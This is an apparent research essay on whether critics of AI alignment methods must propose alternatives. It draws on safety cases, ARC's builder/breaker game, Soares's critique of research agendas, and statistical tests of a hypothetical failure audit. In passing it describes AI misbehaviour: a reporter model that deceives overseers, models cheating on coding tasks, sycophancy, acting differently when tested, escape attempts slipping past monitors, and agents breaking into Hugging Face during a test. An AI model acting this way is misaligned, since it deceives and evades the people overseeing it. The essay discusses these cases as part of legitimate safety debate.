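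They measured confidence as the number of identified doubts an engineer has eliminated. If the engineer has identified $n$ doubts and eliminated $i$ of them, the confidence is $i|n$, read as "$i$ out of $n$". This is a record of work done, not a probability. Eliminating two doubts out of three does not make the light 67% likely to come on, since the remaining doubt may be the serious one. A critic who adds a well-founded doubt turns $3|3$ into $3|4$, which leaves the builder with a doubt to answer even if the critic proposes no other lamp.

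The three doubts about the light lead to a fourth, that it might fail for a reason nobody has listed, which is also an undercutting defeater. An engineer who knows lamps well can mostly dismiss this doubt. It is much harder to dismiss with AI systems, whose failures have repeatedly surprised their developers. When thezvi reviewed OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases, he worried about the habit of enumerating risks. He thought that even a developer who did everything on the list would not have what he would call a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, although he still wanted OpenAI to do it all.

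OpenAI published those guidelines with its September 2026 proposal to require safety documentation before frontier training runs continue, and they give critics a formal role. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, reports that a member of another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently assesses the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The dissenter's job does not include devising another way to train the model.

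In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, then proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. They left open who would enforce this. So at least one leading developer accepts in principle that the builder carries the burden of proof, and critics can hold it to that without offering a research programme.

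A safety case can miss serious dangers, partly because the people who write it usually want to go ahead. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all fourteen people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people responsible assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe. They had treated the document as paperwork. An independent critic looking for flaws would have been useful to them, even one who couldn't design aircraft.

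A deeper objection is that nothing is perfectly safe, so people have to decide how much safety is enough, which is hard to do without asking what else they could do. The value of a halt, for instance, depends on its drawbacks as well as on the risks of continuing. A rule that forbids any unproven step could also block research that would reduce the danger.

British safety law requires an operator to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means comparing the present design with possible improvements. The operator has to look for those improvements and justify leaving them out, so a critic does not have to supply them. The Health and Safety Executive also sets an upper limit, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), of about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for a worker. Above that limit, it will normally treat an activity as unacceptable whatever its benefits. For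 AI, nobody has agreed on a limit of this kind or knows how to measure the risk that well, so a critic who appeals to the burden of proof still has to argue about how much proof is enough.

### Maier's rule

A critic may also have good reason not to offer an alternative yet. The psychologist Norman Maier noticed that groups tend to propose solutions as soon as they start discussing a problem. The members then argue over those proposals, become attached to their own, and overlook better ones. He told groups to discuss a problem as thoroughly as possible before suggesting any solution. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, reported this rule in *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World* (1988), and Yudkowsky took it up in *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* (2007). Yudkowsky thought the rule mattered more for harder problems. He complained that most people he met took no more than fifteen seconds to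 decide how to build an AI that would have a good effect on the world.

To support this, Dawes described an experiment in which participants played three assembly-line workers and a foreman. The workers rotated among three jobs of different difficulty, mainly because the ablest worker feared boredom. An efficiency expert had told them that production would rise by 20% if each worker stuck to the job that suited their ability. Groups without special instructions quickly began to argue about productivity versus boredom. Groups that followed Maier's rule were much more likely to see that the two abler workers could alternate between the two harder jobs while the third kept the easiest one. That arrangement raised production by 19% and left the ablest worker some variety.

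This is suggestive, but it is one role-playing exercise in which the experimenter already knew the good answer, and Dawes limited his claim to problems with objectively good solutions. Later work supports part of the explanation. In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt gave people information that pointed to the best choice only when combined. Those who first learned what the others preferred paid less attention to the information and chose worse. But an earlier experiment by Maier and Richard Hoffman suggests that proposing something early may do little harm if the group keeps looking. They asked groups that had already solved a problem to solve it again, and the second solutions tended to be better.

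Some problems are also hard to understand in advance. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that planners dealing with problems such as poverty find out what the problem is by considering ways to solve it. Alignment may be like this. Developers learned about sycophancy by training models on human feedback and seeing what happened, and they might never have noticed it through abstract discussion.

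Maier's rule is still a fair defence of a critic who has just found a fault. A group that listens only to people with a solution will hear mostly from people attached to one, and may learn of the fault much later. But Maier wanted groups to propose solutions in the end, so the rule is a weak defence of a critic who never proposes any. It also hardly applies to MIRI, which lacked a plan in 2022 because it had tried and failed to find a promising one.

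### The political argument

The German philosopher Theodor Adorno thought the demand that critics offer something positive protects whatever already exists. In *Critique* (1969), he complained that people in Germany rarely mentioned criticism without adding the word "constructive", as if only those who could do better had a right to object. He thought this requirement weakened criticism from the start. He also thought that someone who identifies precisely what is false already has some idea of what would be better.

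The philosopher Raymond Geuss developed the argument in *Must Criticism Be Constructive?* (2014). He wrote that people who demand constructive criticism usually also decide what counts as constructive, and that they tend to recognise only proposals they could adopt without giving up much. The German collection *Was ist Kritik?* (Jaeggi and Wesche, 2009) discusses an earlier essay in which Geuss described a "bourgeois" way of thinking, which assumes that the world is basically in order and looks only for improvements within the existing framework. He asked whether such optimism could make people complicit in serious wrongs.

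If a developer asks critics for a better way to train frontier models, a critic who thinks that nobody should train them yet has no acceptable answer, because the question rules out a halt. Developers do not always rule out a halt, however. InfoCom reports that OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models to work on safety, although this put it at some competitive disadvantage, so it evidently considers at least a temporary halt an option.

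A demand that suits powerful people can still be reasonable. The commenter who asked MIRI for its plan in 2022 had no power over anyone, and it was a sensible question. The American philosopher Richard Rorty had a more principled reason for wanting alternatives. Jaeggi and Wesche quote his view that the best way to expose an existing practice seems to be to suggest another one. He doubted that critics had any standard for showing that a new practice would be progress, though Jaeggi and Wesche point out that he did not deny that practices could need changing.

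Calling a sculpture bad seems to require some idea of a good one, and Adorno's main difficulty is similar. Freyenhagen (2008), in *No easy way out*, set out the objection. Adorno judges society by some standard, and justifying that standard requires knowledge of the good. But Adorno held that nobody can have this knowledge in present society, so he cannot justify his judgements. Freyenhagen considered four replies and, in that paper, rejected only the claim that Adorno was merely describing society and not judging it.

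In *Adorno's critique of late capitalism*, Freyenhagen (2011) denied that criticism requires knowledge of the good. On his reading, Adorno knew that certain things were bad, above all the murder of the European Jews, and this was enough to condemn a society that had produced them and might do so again. It was also enough to give some practical guidance. Adorno wanted people to arrange their thoughts and actions so that Auschwitz would not happen again, and they can try to do this without a picture of the ideal society.

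This defence is weakest on how Adorno could know what he claimed to know. He thought modern capitalism had damaged people's minds so badly that they could not imagine a radically different society. If so, it is hard to see why their judgement of what is bad should be more reliable. Freyenhagen notes that Adorno thought a lucky few, who had escaped full integration into society, were still able to criticise it. As a critic himself, Adorno had some reason to want this to be true.

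Critics of alignment methods do not need to say what a good future would be like. Yudkowsky's test is purely negative. It requires only that a powerful AGI not kill everyone, so people who disagree completely about what future they want can still accept it. The critics' dispute with developers is mostly about what the systems will do, since hardly anyone on either side doubts that human extinction would be bad.

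Other contributors to the collection disagree about whether a critic needs a positive picture. Maeve Cooke thinks that anyone who criticises the social causes of failed lives unavoidably relies on some notion of a good society, and that such a picture also helps move people to act. But the picture she has in mind is a fiction that gives people a sense of direction, not a blueprint, so even on her view a critic could do without a worked-out research programme.

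Rüdiger Bittner agrees that a criticism needs no alternative, although he rejects much of Adorno's reasoning, including the claim to criticise society as a whole. According to Jaeggi and Wesche's summary, he holds that criticism may be constructive but need not be. A statement that something is bad is complete without any mention of what would be better. He allows that people may reach such a judgement by weighing alternatives. Someone can find that a monitor misses half of all escape attempts without considering any other monitor, but to decide that this is too many to justify running the model, they would usually have to think about what they could do instead.

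## The case that a critic's duties depend on the claim

On the claim-relative view, critics must support what they assert or recommend. Someone who says a monitor misses too many escape attempts to be relied on must therefore provide more support than someone who only reports how many it misses.

A critic who claims only that there is a gap in the argument for a method must say where it is, as Heawood did with Kempe's proof. For an alignment method, the weak step might be the inference from good behaviour in tests to good behaviour after release, and the critic must give a reason to doubt it. A general feeling that the argument is unconvincing is not enough, because the developer can't tell what evidence would answer it.

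A critic who says a method will fail is making a prediction. They have to say what will go wrong, in what kind of system and why, in enough detail that others could later tell whether it had happened. Having a rival method would not make the prediction any more likely to be true.

A critic who recommends that researchers move to other work has a different duty, which is to compare that work with what they are doing now. The alternative need not be the critic's own idea. An adviser to a medical charity, for example, can argue for moving money from one disease to another without knowing how to cure either.

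A critic who recommends a halt has to compare it with continuing. That means estimating how dangerous the systems are, what people would lose by waiting, and whether other developers would carry on anyway. The critic can usually do this without a research programme. But critics who want a halt so that researchers have time to solve alignment should be able to say why more time would help.

The claim-relative view matches the stand-alone view on gaps and predictions, and the comparative view on recommendations. But even a critic who makes a recommendation can often name a better use of effort or a safer course of action without inventing an alignment method.

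### Accepting a method and pursuing it

A critic can fault a method without demanding that everyone stop working on it, though people often hear criticism as that demand. In *Progress and Its Problems*, Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. He thought scientists could reasonably pursue a theory that was well behind its rivals if it was making faster progress. Galileo's mechanics was like this in its early years, when it explained much less than Aristotle's.

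*Scientific Method*, a chapter of a textbook on the history and philosophy of science, gives string theory as a current example. Physicists develop it hoping it will one day explain all the fundamental forces and particles, but they do not accept it as the best available description of them.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two attitudes can be. Suppose a method has probability $p$ of keeping a very capable AI system aligned. Research on it costs $c$, and success would be worth $V$, so the research pays for itself if $pV>c$. Relying on the method brings a benefit $B$ if it works and a loss $L$ if it doesn't, which makes sense only if

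$$pB>(1-p)L,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{L}{B+L}$$

If $p$ is 5%, the research is worthwhile whenever success would be worth more than twenty times the cost. But if failure would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, nobody should rely on the method until $p$ is above 99%. A critic who shows that a method is nowhere near that standard has not shown that researchers should drop it, and a developer needs more than evidence of promise to show that anyone can depend on it.

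Pursuing a method and relying on it are harder to separate in AI than in physics. String theorists risk little beyond their own careers, but alignment researchers who want to test a method on a very capable model need someone to build that model first. The test itself can also do harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one. Researchers who pursue a method at the frontier may therefore have to rely on it, or at least on the sandbox around it.

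### Builders and breakers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made criticism without an alternative part of its working method. ARC is a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who had earlier led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. ARC's 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a game between a "builder", who proposes a way to train an AI model, and a "breaker", who tries to construct a case in which the proposal works badly.

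ARC was working on how to get a model to report what it knows. Its example was an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the cameras will show after each plan it might carry out, and people choose a plan by looking at the predicted footage. A thief could defeat this by putting a picture of the diamond in front of a camera. The system might know that the diamond would be gone, while the people would see nothing wrong.

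The builder first proposes training a "reporter", an added component that reads the system's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. The breaker replies that the reporter might learn to give whatever answer a person watching the footage would believe. In the training cases those people are right, so this reporter gets the same score as an honest one. It gives wrong answers only when someone fools the cameras, which is when people need it. The builder then has to change the proposal, and the breaker looks for another failure.

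A breaker, who argues that a builder's proposed strategy fails, owes the builder only a specific case in which it would fail. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC said it could describe such a case for every strategy it had thought of so far, and offered outsiders between $5,000 and $50,000 for new strategies. It evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of them. ARC also published one or two counterexamples to each of several outside approaches, although it had no solution of its own.

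The counterexamples work so well because the builder is claiming that a strategy works even in the worst case. ARC wanted to solve alignment in that case, so even an unlikely failure counts, and ARC accepted that its cases "may or may not come up in practice". If a builder claimed only that a strategy would work on most of the models people are likely to train, the same counterexample might not refute that claim. A breaker who wanted to predict failure in practice would need evidence about the kind of reporter that training tends to produce.

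The game also needs a builder to propose solutions. If everyone at ARC had only looked for failures, they would soon have run out of proposals to test. This is a reason for a field to have both kinds of work, which one researcher can do in turn, but it does not oblige every critic to propose solutions.

### A test for other people's agendas

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares went further than a breaker by criticising the priorities of a whole field. He expected AI systems to reach a point, which he called the "sharp left turn", where their abilities suddenly generalise far beyond their training but their alignment does not. He judged each research agenda by whether it would help with this problem if it succeeded on its own terms.

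Soares applied it to about a dozen approaches, most of which he listed under the names of people who worked on them. One was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could simply ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares asked what would keep a system truthful after the turn, and thought the proposal assumed an answer to the problem it was meant to solve. He had two doubts about ARC's reporter. First, a system might gain its new abilities from something other than training, much as people owe most of their technology to culture rather than genes, and its developers could not then easily train the bad behaviour away. Second, the reporter might not be able to read the system's new concepts.

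Soares thought John Wentworth's work on "natural abstractions" aimed at the central problem. Wentworth suspected that very different minds will find the same concepts useful, which might let people identify those concepts inside an AI system. Soares did not believe this hypothesis and expected the agenda to fail, but he was glad that someone was trying it. In Laudan's terms, he supported pursuing the agenda without accepting it. By his rough count, four or five approaches aimed at the central problem, and at least nine either assumed it away or tried to avoid it.

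Soares wrote that if about two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas of this kind, he would start to think the odds might be favourable, even if he expected each one to fail. The reasoning is easy to reproduce. If $n$ independent agendas each have probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each agenda has a 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 14% for five agendas and 95% for a hundred. These figures assume that the agendas succeed or fail independently. If there is a 60% chance that they all share a fatal assumption, the chance that at least one works cannot exceed 40%, however many there are.

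Soares recommended that researchers spend their effort differently, and he gave the comparison such a recommendation needs, including examples of work he wanted more of. He offered no solution because he had tried for a few years to find one and failed. He wrote in a footnote, "Turns out I wasn't all that good at it." If researchers had listened only to critics with a promising agenda, they would have missed his test as well as his failed attempts.

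The comparison has weaknesses. Soares wrote most of the dialogues himself, with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them. He also said that MIRI had funded, or offered to fund, most of the people whose work he thought addressed the problem. He said the funding followed from his opinion of their work, but a reader might still want a second opinion from someone outside MIRI.

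One of the people behind the proposal for truthful AI replied in the comments that it was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment. They hoped it would strengthen society and draw more people into related work. They also could not see the hard part clearly, and thought that attacking it directly too early would probably miss the point. They accepted that Soares could blame them for working on something else, but not for misunderstanding what they were doing. So the claims of the people being criticized matter as well as the critic's. Showing that an agenda does not solve a problem is no objection to people who never said it would, though it can still be a reason to put more effort elsewhere.

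### The demand for predictions

Soares's test depends on a failure that nobody has yet seen, and some opponents think this is the real weakness of such criticism. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue there that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and were defending their own work as well as an opinion.

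Barnett and colleagues agreed that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence that already exists. They wanted a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, and called a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". Millions of people use AI models every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers train models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compared this argument to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. They held that this is possible, but that nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

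They also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had not foreseen today's language models or how easily developers would get them to behave well, and had always explained afterwards that their theory fitted the new facts. But Soares had given part of that explanation beforehand. In his 2022 post, he described people who expected to test his view by seeing whether language models had unusual trouble with ethical questions. He answered that his model did not predict such trouble, or much more advance evidence of any kind. This warning does not make his view any easier to check, though.

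One commenter on the essay replied that logical arguments are evidence too. If someone can work out how a more capable model could deceive its trainers, that is a reason to worry about future models even if current ones can't do it. S.K., who answered the essay passage by passage on the forum LessWrong, argued that no current model could take over or survive without people, so the fact that none has tried shows little about what a model would do if it could.

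Pessimists also argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. Someone playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. That is true, but a good player watching the game can usually see the position getting worse. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it should be next month.

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some evidence from current models. They list failures such as cheating on coding tasks and sycophancy, which they say look just like what their theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues answered that these are very human faults. S.K. disagreed and pointed to stranger behaviour, such as one ChatGPT model's obsession with spirals. Whoever is right, citing the list has a consequence. For any hypothesis $H$ and possible observation $E$,

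$$P(H)=P(H\mid E)P(E)+P(H\mid \neg E)P(\neg E)$$

so if seeing $E$ would make someone more confident in $H$, failing to see it has to make them less confident. The two changes can be very unequal. Suppose someone gives the theory even odds, and a certain strange failure has a 10% chance of turning up if the theory is true and a 1% chance if it is false. Seeing the failure raises the theory's probability to 91%, while not seeing it lowers it only to about 48%. Pessimists can therefore treat bad behaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence. They can't treat good behaviour as no evidence at all, and they should be able to say in advance which failures would count.

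The same demand applies to optimists. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through a long middle period in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, so developers can find and fix problems. A pessimist may expect those fixes to work only until a system is strong enough to defeat any attempt to control it. Both expect today's chatbots to behave well most of the time, so good behaviour today is little evidence for one view over the other. Optimists can still point out that cars and aircraft became safer through repeated testing and repair, but they would need to show that AI resembles those cases.

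It is still fairer to ask a critic for a prediction than for an agenda, because the result of a prediction is evidence about whether the critic is right. If Soares invented a good alignment method, that would not show that feedback training will fail. But some true claims have conclusions that can't be tested early. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will collapse under forty tonnes cannot prove it by driving a car across, but people can ask to see her calculations and test the steel.

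Pessimists can meet a similar demand by separating the premises of their argument. Researchers can already measure some of these, such as how often a model behaves differently when it notices it is being tested. The reader who defended logical arguments complained that when researchers demonstrate worrying behaviour, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. Anyone who asks for a prediction should therefore say beforehand what sort of result they would accept.

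### Retreating to a weaker claim

If critics' duties depend on what they claim, they can always reduce those duties by claiming less. A critic might tell the public that current methods will lead to human extinction but, when asked for a prediction, say only that developers have not shown their methods to be safe. The critic might then go back to predicting extinction when no one is questioning the claim.

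In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005) compared this manoeuvre to life in a medieval castle. People preferred to live in the bailey, a pleasant area that was hard to defend, and withdrew under attack to the motte, a cramped tower on a mound. Barnett and colleagues wondered whether the pessimists had done something similar, with claims that had always been vague enough to fit any observation. Requiring an agenda from every critic might seem a simple way to stop this manoeuvre.

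Requiring critics to have a research agenda would not stop them from switching between claims, because a critic with an agenda can switch just as easily. A developer can also switch, by calling a method a solution in public and one safeguard among many when questioned. Putting the claim in writing does more to prevent this. ARC's breaker would find it hard to switch, since each counterexample concerns a particular strategy and a particular case. Soares made it somewhat harder for himself to switch by publishing verdicts on named agendas.

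Other people can also insist that critics who retreat to a weaker claim give up whatever depended on the stronger one. If someone wants to close a research programme because it is certain to fail, and then retreats to saying only that nobody has shown it will work, they have lost their reason for closing it. A recommendation to halt may still be justified after the same retreat. S.K. imagined a superintelligence with a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, and thought it would be wrong to build it until the chance of genocide was negligible. Someone who argues this way has to defend the 20% estimate and the comparison with waiting, but doesn't have to show that extinction is nearly certain.

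An apparent retreat to a weaker claim may also be a disagreement among critics. One reader of the essay thought the general case for worry did not require AI preferences to be alien, since a superintelligence with merely different aims could also be dangerous. Another replied that alien preferences were essential to Yudkowsky and Soares's own argument. If a developer hears the strong claim from one person and the weak claim from another, that doesn't show that either has changed position.

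Some critics also weaken their claims because they have learned something, and nobody should discourage that. A critic who has honestly changed their mind will keep to the weaker claim next time, even with a friendlier audience. This is easy to check in a safety review, where the dissent is in writing and the training team has to answer it, but much harder in public debate, where most people hear only one version of the claim.

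## Whether evidence can count against a method when no rival is specified

Statisticians have argued for about a century over whether a result can count against a hypothesis without a comparison to another hypothesis. If a comparison is always needed, a critic who can point to failures of the current approach to alignment but has no alternative seems unable to use them as evidence against it.

In a hypothetical case, a developer claims that its method keeps failures to 1% of the episodes in which a model works on a task. Auditors check 200 randomly chosen episodes and find 7 failures, when about 2 would be expected if the claim were true. A critic wants to use this result against the claim but has no other method to offer.

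### Tests with and without an alternative

Ronald Fisher, who made significance tests popular in the 1920s, thought researchers could test a hypothesis without naming an alternative. In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), he described a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. He proposed giving her eight cups, four of each kind, and asking her to pick out the four with the milk in first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone who can't taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right. If she succeeds, researchers can conclude that either she was very lucky or she can taste something, even if they have no theory of how she does it.

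In the audit example, the hypothesis to test is that each episode fails independently with probability 1%. If $X$ is the number of failures, then

$$P(X\ge 7)=\sum_{k=7}^{200}\binom{200}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{200-k}\approx 0.004$$

which is far below the 5% that researchers usually take as their threshold. On Fisher's approach the critic can stop here.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson argued in 1933 that researchers can't choose a good test without an alternative hypothesis. A result's improbability alone doesn't count against a hypothesis. Suppose the auditors had found failures only in the 30th and 112th episodes. If the developer's claim is true, the chance of failures in exactly those two episodes is about 1 in 73,000, yet two is the number of failures we would expect. Fisher's test avoids this problem by adding up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the one observed, but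 someone has to decide what "extreme" means. Counting seven *or more* failures makes sense only because the critic suspects that the true rate is higher than 1%.

Neyman and Pearson wanted researchers to state the alternative they suspected and then choose the test with the most power, which is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis if that alternative is true. If the auditors reject the developer's claim whenever they find seven or more failures, they will reject it 88% of the time when the true failure rate is 5%, but only 11% of the time when it is 2%. Power matters most when a method passes. Six failures or fewer would be good evidence against a 5% rate but almost no evidence against a 2% rate, so a developer who cites a passed test should say which failure rates the test was likely to detect.

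Neyman and Pearson required an alternative hypothesis, but here that alternative is another failure rate for the same method. A critic can meet this requirement by saying "I think it fails about 5% of the time," without knowing how to build a better method.

The same is true of likelihoodism, which makes the comparison part of the definition of evidence. Richard Royall, in *Statistical Evidence* (1997), and Elliott Sober, in *Evidence and Evolution* (2008), held that evidence $E$ can only favour one hypothesis over another. It favours $H_1$ over $H_2$ if

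$$\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}>1$$

and the size of the ratio measures how strongly. Sober pointed out that if a hypothesis rules out an observation, making that observation refutes it, but that this rule has no counterpart for observations that are merely improbable. A hypothesis may make a result very improbable and still be the best one available, because its rivals make the result more improbable still.

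The probability of exactly seven failures is about 0.0033 if the failure rate is 1% and 0.0896 if it is 5%, so the audits support 5% over 1% by a factor of about 27. Royall suggested treating a ratio of 8 as fairly strong evidence and 32 as strong. But if a critic exaggerates and says that the method fails one time in five, the same audits support the developer's 1% over the critic's 20% by more than 500 million to one.

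### How much the rival changes the result

Likelihoodists do not try to say how far anyone should believe the developer. That also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. Call the claim $H$ and suppose the critic starts out giving it a probability of 0.8. By Bayes's theorem,

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)P(H)}{P(E\mid H)P(H)+P(E\mid \neg H)P(\neg H)}$$

If the only rival is a 5% failure rate, this becomes

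$$\frac{0.0033\times 0.8}{0.0033\times 0.8+0.0896\times 0.2}\approx 0.13$$

so the critic should now think the claim is probably false.

Now suppose that the critic will say only that the claim is wrong. The rival is then the catch-all hypothesis, which is that none of the specified hypotheses is true. To use the theorem, the critic still has to say how probable seven failures would be if the catch-all were true. One way is to spread its probability evenly over every failure rate $r$ from 0 to 100%, which gives

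$$P(E\mid \neg H)=\int_0^1\binom{200}{7}r^7(1-r)^{193}\,dr=\frac{1}{201}\approx 0.0050$$

because every number of failures from 0 to 200 is then equally probable. The probability of the claim falls only to

$$\frac{0.0033\times 0.8}{0.0033\times 0.8+0.0050\times 0.2}\approx 0.73$$

Both calculations use the same audits and starting probability. The vague critic does badly because most of the catch-all's probability falls on results like 60 failures or 150, which did not happen. The critic doesn't have to be exact, though. If the catch-all covers only rates from 0 to 10%, again evenly, the probability of the claim falls to about 0.21.

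A critic who specifies how a method would fail therefore makes the evidence count for more. For example, the critic might argue beforehand that the model will conceal its mistakes on long tasks, and that long tasks make up about 5% of its work. The critic needs some understanding of the present method to do this, but not a replacement for it.

### Checking a model without naming a rival

Some statisticians who use Bayes's theorem think it is the wrong tool for judging whether a hypothesis is any good. In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, Box (1982) restated his 1980 theory that scientists need two kinds of inference. In estimation, they assume a model and use Bayes's theorem to work out its unknown quantities. In criticism, they ask whether the data look like something the model would produce.

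For criticism, Box calculated the predictive distribution, which gives the probability of every possible result $y$ before the data arrive. If $A$ stands for the model's assumptions and $\theta$ for its unknown quantities, the distribution is

$$p(y\mid A)=\int p(y\mid\theta,A)\,p(\theta\mid A)\,d\theta$$

A researcher then calculates the chance, under the model, of a result at least as improbable as the one observed. In Box's example, someone expects a success rate of around 20% and runs ten trials. With three successes, the chance is 0.42, and there is no reason to doubt the model. With eight, it is 0.0013, and something is probably wrong with the model, most likely the expectation of 20%. If the researcher starts out certain of the rate, the check becomes an ordinary significance test. For the audits, it gives the same 0.004 as Fisher's test.

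Box also explained why comparing the available models isn't enough. Suppose a scientist considers three models and, given the data, their probabilities are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The third looks almost certain. But there may be a fourth model that nobody has thought of, and if the data make it a thousand times more probable than the other three together, the third model's probability is just under 0.001. Comparing the three known models would never reveal this. Studying where the third model fits the data badly might, and it might also give some clues about the fourth.

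Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, defended this kind of checking and described how it had changed one of Gelman's own studies. He and a colleague studied how partisan bias in American state legislatures changes when politicians redraw the electoral districts. They began with the usual model, which assumes that redrawing shifts the bias by the same amount everywhere. When they plotted the data, the model plainly didn't fit. They had no other model in mind at that point, but the plot suggested one, and the new model led them to a different conclusion, that redrawing mainly reduced partisan bias, whichever party it had favoured.

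A critic could do something similar with the audits. Suppose the critic decides in advance to look at the 50 longest episodes, and all seven failures turn out to be among them. If failures were equally likely in every episode, the chance of this would be

$$\frac{\binom{50}{7}}{\binom{200}{7}}\approx\frac{1}{23{,}000}$$

The critic has now learned something about where the method breaks down, and so has the developer. Nobody has compared it with another method.

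Gelman and Shalizi acknowledged limits to such checks. They think every model in social science is false, so enough data will reject any of them, and the useful question is how a model fails. With two million audited episodes, auditors could decisively reject the 1% claim if the true rate were 1.05%, but hardly anyone should care about so small a difference. They also warned that significance tests can greatly overstate the evidence against a hypothesis. In the audits, the failure rate that best fits seven failures in 200 is 3.5%. Even if that were the only rival, the probability of the 1% claim would fall from 0.8 to only about 0.08. It is therefore a serious mistake to read Fisher's 0.004 as the probability that the developer is right.

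So a check of this kind is a good reason to stop taking a claim for granted, but it can't show how probable the claim still is. Estimating that requires going back to the catch-all hypothesis.

### The probability of evidence given "something else"

*G.A. Barnard* (2017), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, reprints a 1962 discussion in which several statisticians argued about this. George Barnard said that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. Leonard Savage answered that you can always complete the list by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" is likely to be very vague, but thought this workable as long as people can honestly tell themselves that "something else" is improbable.

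Barnard was not satisfied. He asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and said, "We do not know." Dennis Lindley thought Barnard was making a fuss about nothing. He held that all probabilities are conditional, so statisticians can report what follows if one of the suggested hypotheses is true, and add a new hypothesis when somebody thinks of it. Barnard replied that two such reports can't be compared if they rest on different lists of hypotheses. He added that likelihoods already give the odds between two hypotheses, and that the only thing probability is supposed to add is the odds on a hypothesis "as against the rest of the universe".

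People deciding whether to rely on a method want to know this. Lindley's answer is fine for a statistician who can revise the report next year, but it helps a developer much less when they have to decide now whether to train a more capable model.

Savage's condition, that "something else" be improbable, is also not enough. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, showed this with 26 theories about an urn of $10^{15}$ balls. Theory A, with a probability of about one half, is that one ball is labelled Z and all the others are labelled A. Theories B to Y follow the same pattern with their own letters, each half as probable as the one before. Theory Z, with a probability of about 1 in 67 million, is that every ball is labelled Z. Someone draws a ball labelled Z. A person who had dismissed theory Z as too unlikely would still give theory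 A a probability of about one half, because theories A to Y all made this draw equally improbable. When theory Z is included, the probability of theory A falls below one in a million.

They concluded that people can safely ignore improbable theories if at least one theory they do consider makes the evidence reasonably probable. The audits fit this rule. Suppose the catch-all starts at only 1% but, if true, would make the observed number of failures certain. If the auditors find two failures, which is fairly likely under the developer's claim, the probability of that claim falls from 99% to 96%. If they find seven, it falls to 25%. An unlisted explanation matters most when the evidence is improbable under every listed theory, which is also when critics are least likely to have a worked-out rival.

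Laudan (1997), in *How about Bust?*, took the problem of the catch-all as a reason to stop judging theories on their own. He proposed that accepting a theory means holding that it is more reliable than its known rivals, and rejecting it means holding that it is worse than at least one of them. This is the comparative view again, with a better argument than the one Kline had to reconstruct. It doesn't need a catch-all, because it leaves rivals that nobody has thought of out of the comparison.

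But Laudan also described what scientists should do in the worst case after a failed prediction, when they can find no combination of theory and auxiliary assumptions that explains the result and meets his other demands. They should then suspend belief in both the theory and the assumptions. A developer who does this with a method has no grounds for relying on it. So even Laudan's version of the comparative view gives critics most of what they want, once they have found a failure that nobody can explain.

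Mayo's solution was to test smaller claims. She argued that when astronomers measured how far the sun bends starlight, they severely tested the claim that light bends by about the amount Einstein predicted, but not the whole of general relativity. Laudan objected that on this approach no general theory ever gets a severe test. His objection is fair if the question is whether to believe general relativity, but many disputes over alignment methods are about smaller claims. The rivals to "this method fails 1% of the time" are the other possible failure rates, which are easy to list. The catch-all is much harder to handle when the claim is that a model has the values its developers wanted, because nobody knows all the other values it might have or how it would behave in tests if it had them.

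### Unconceived alternatives

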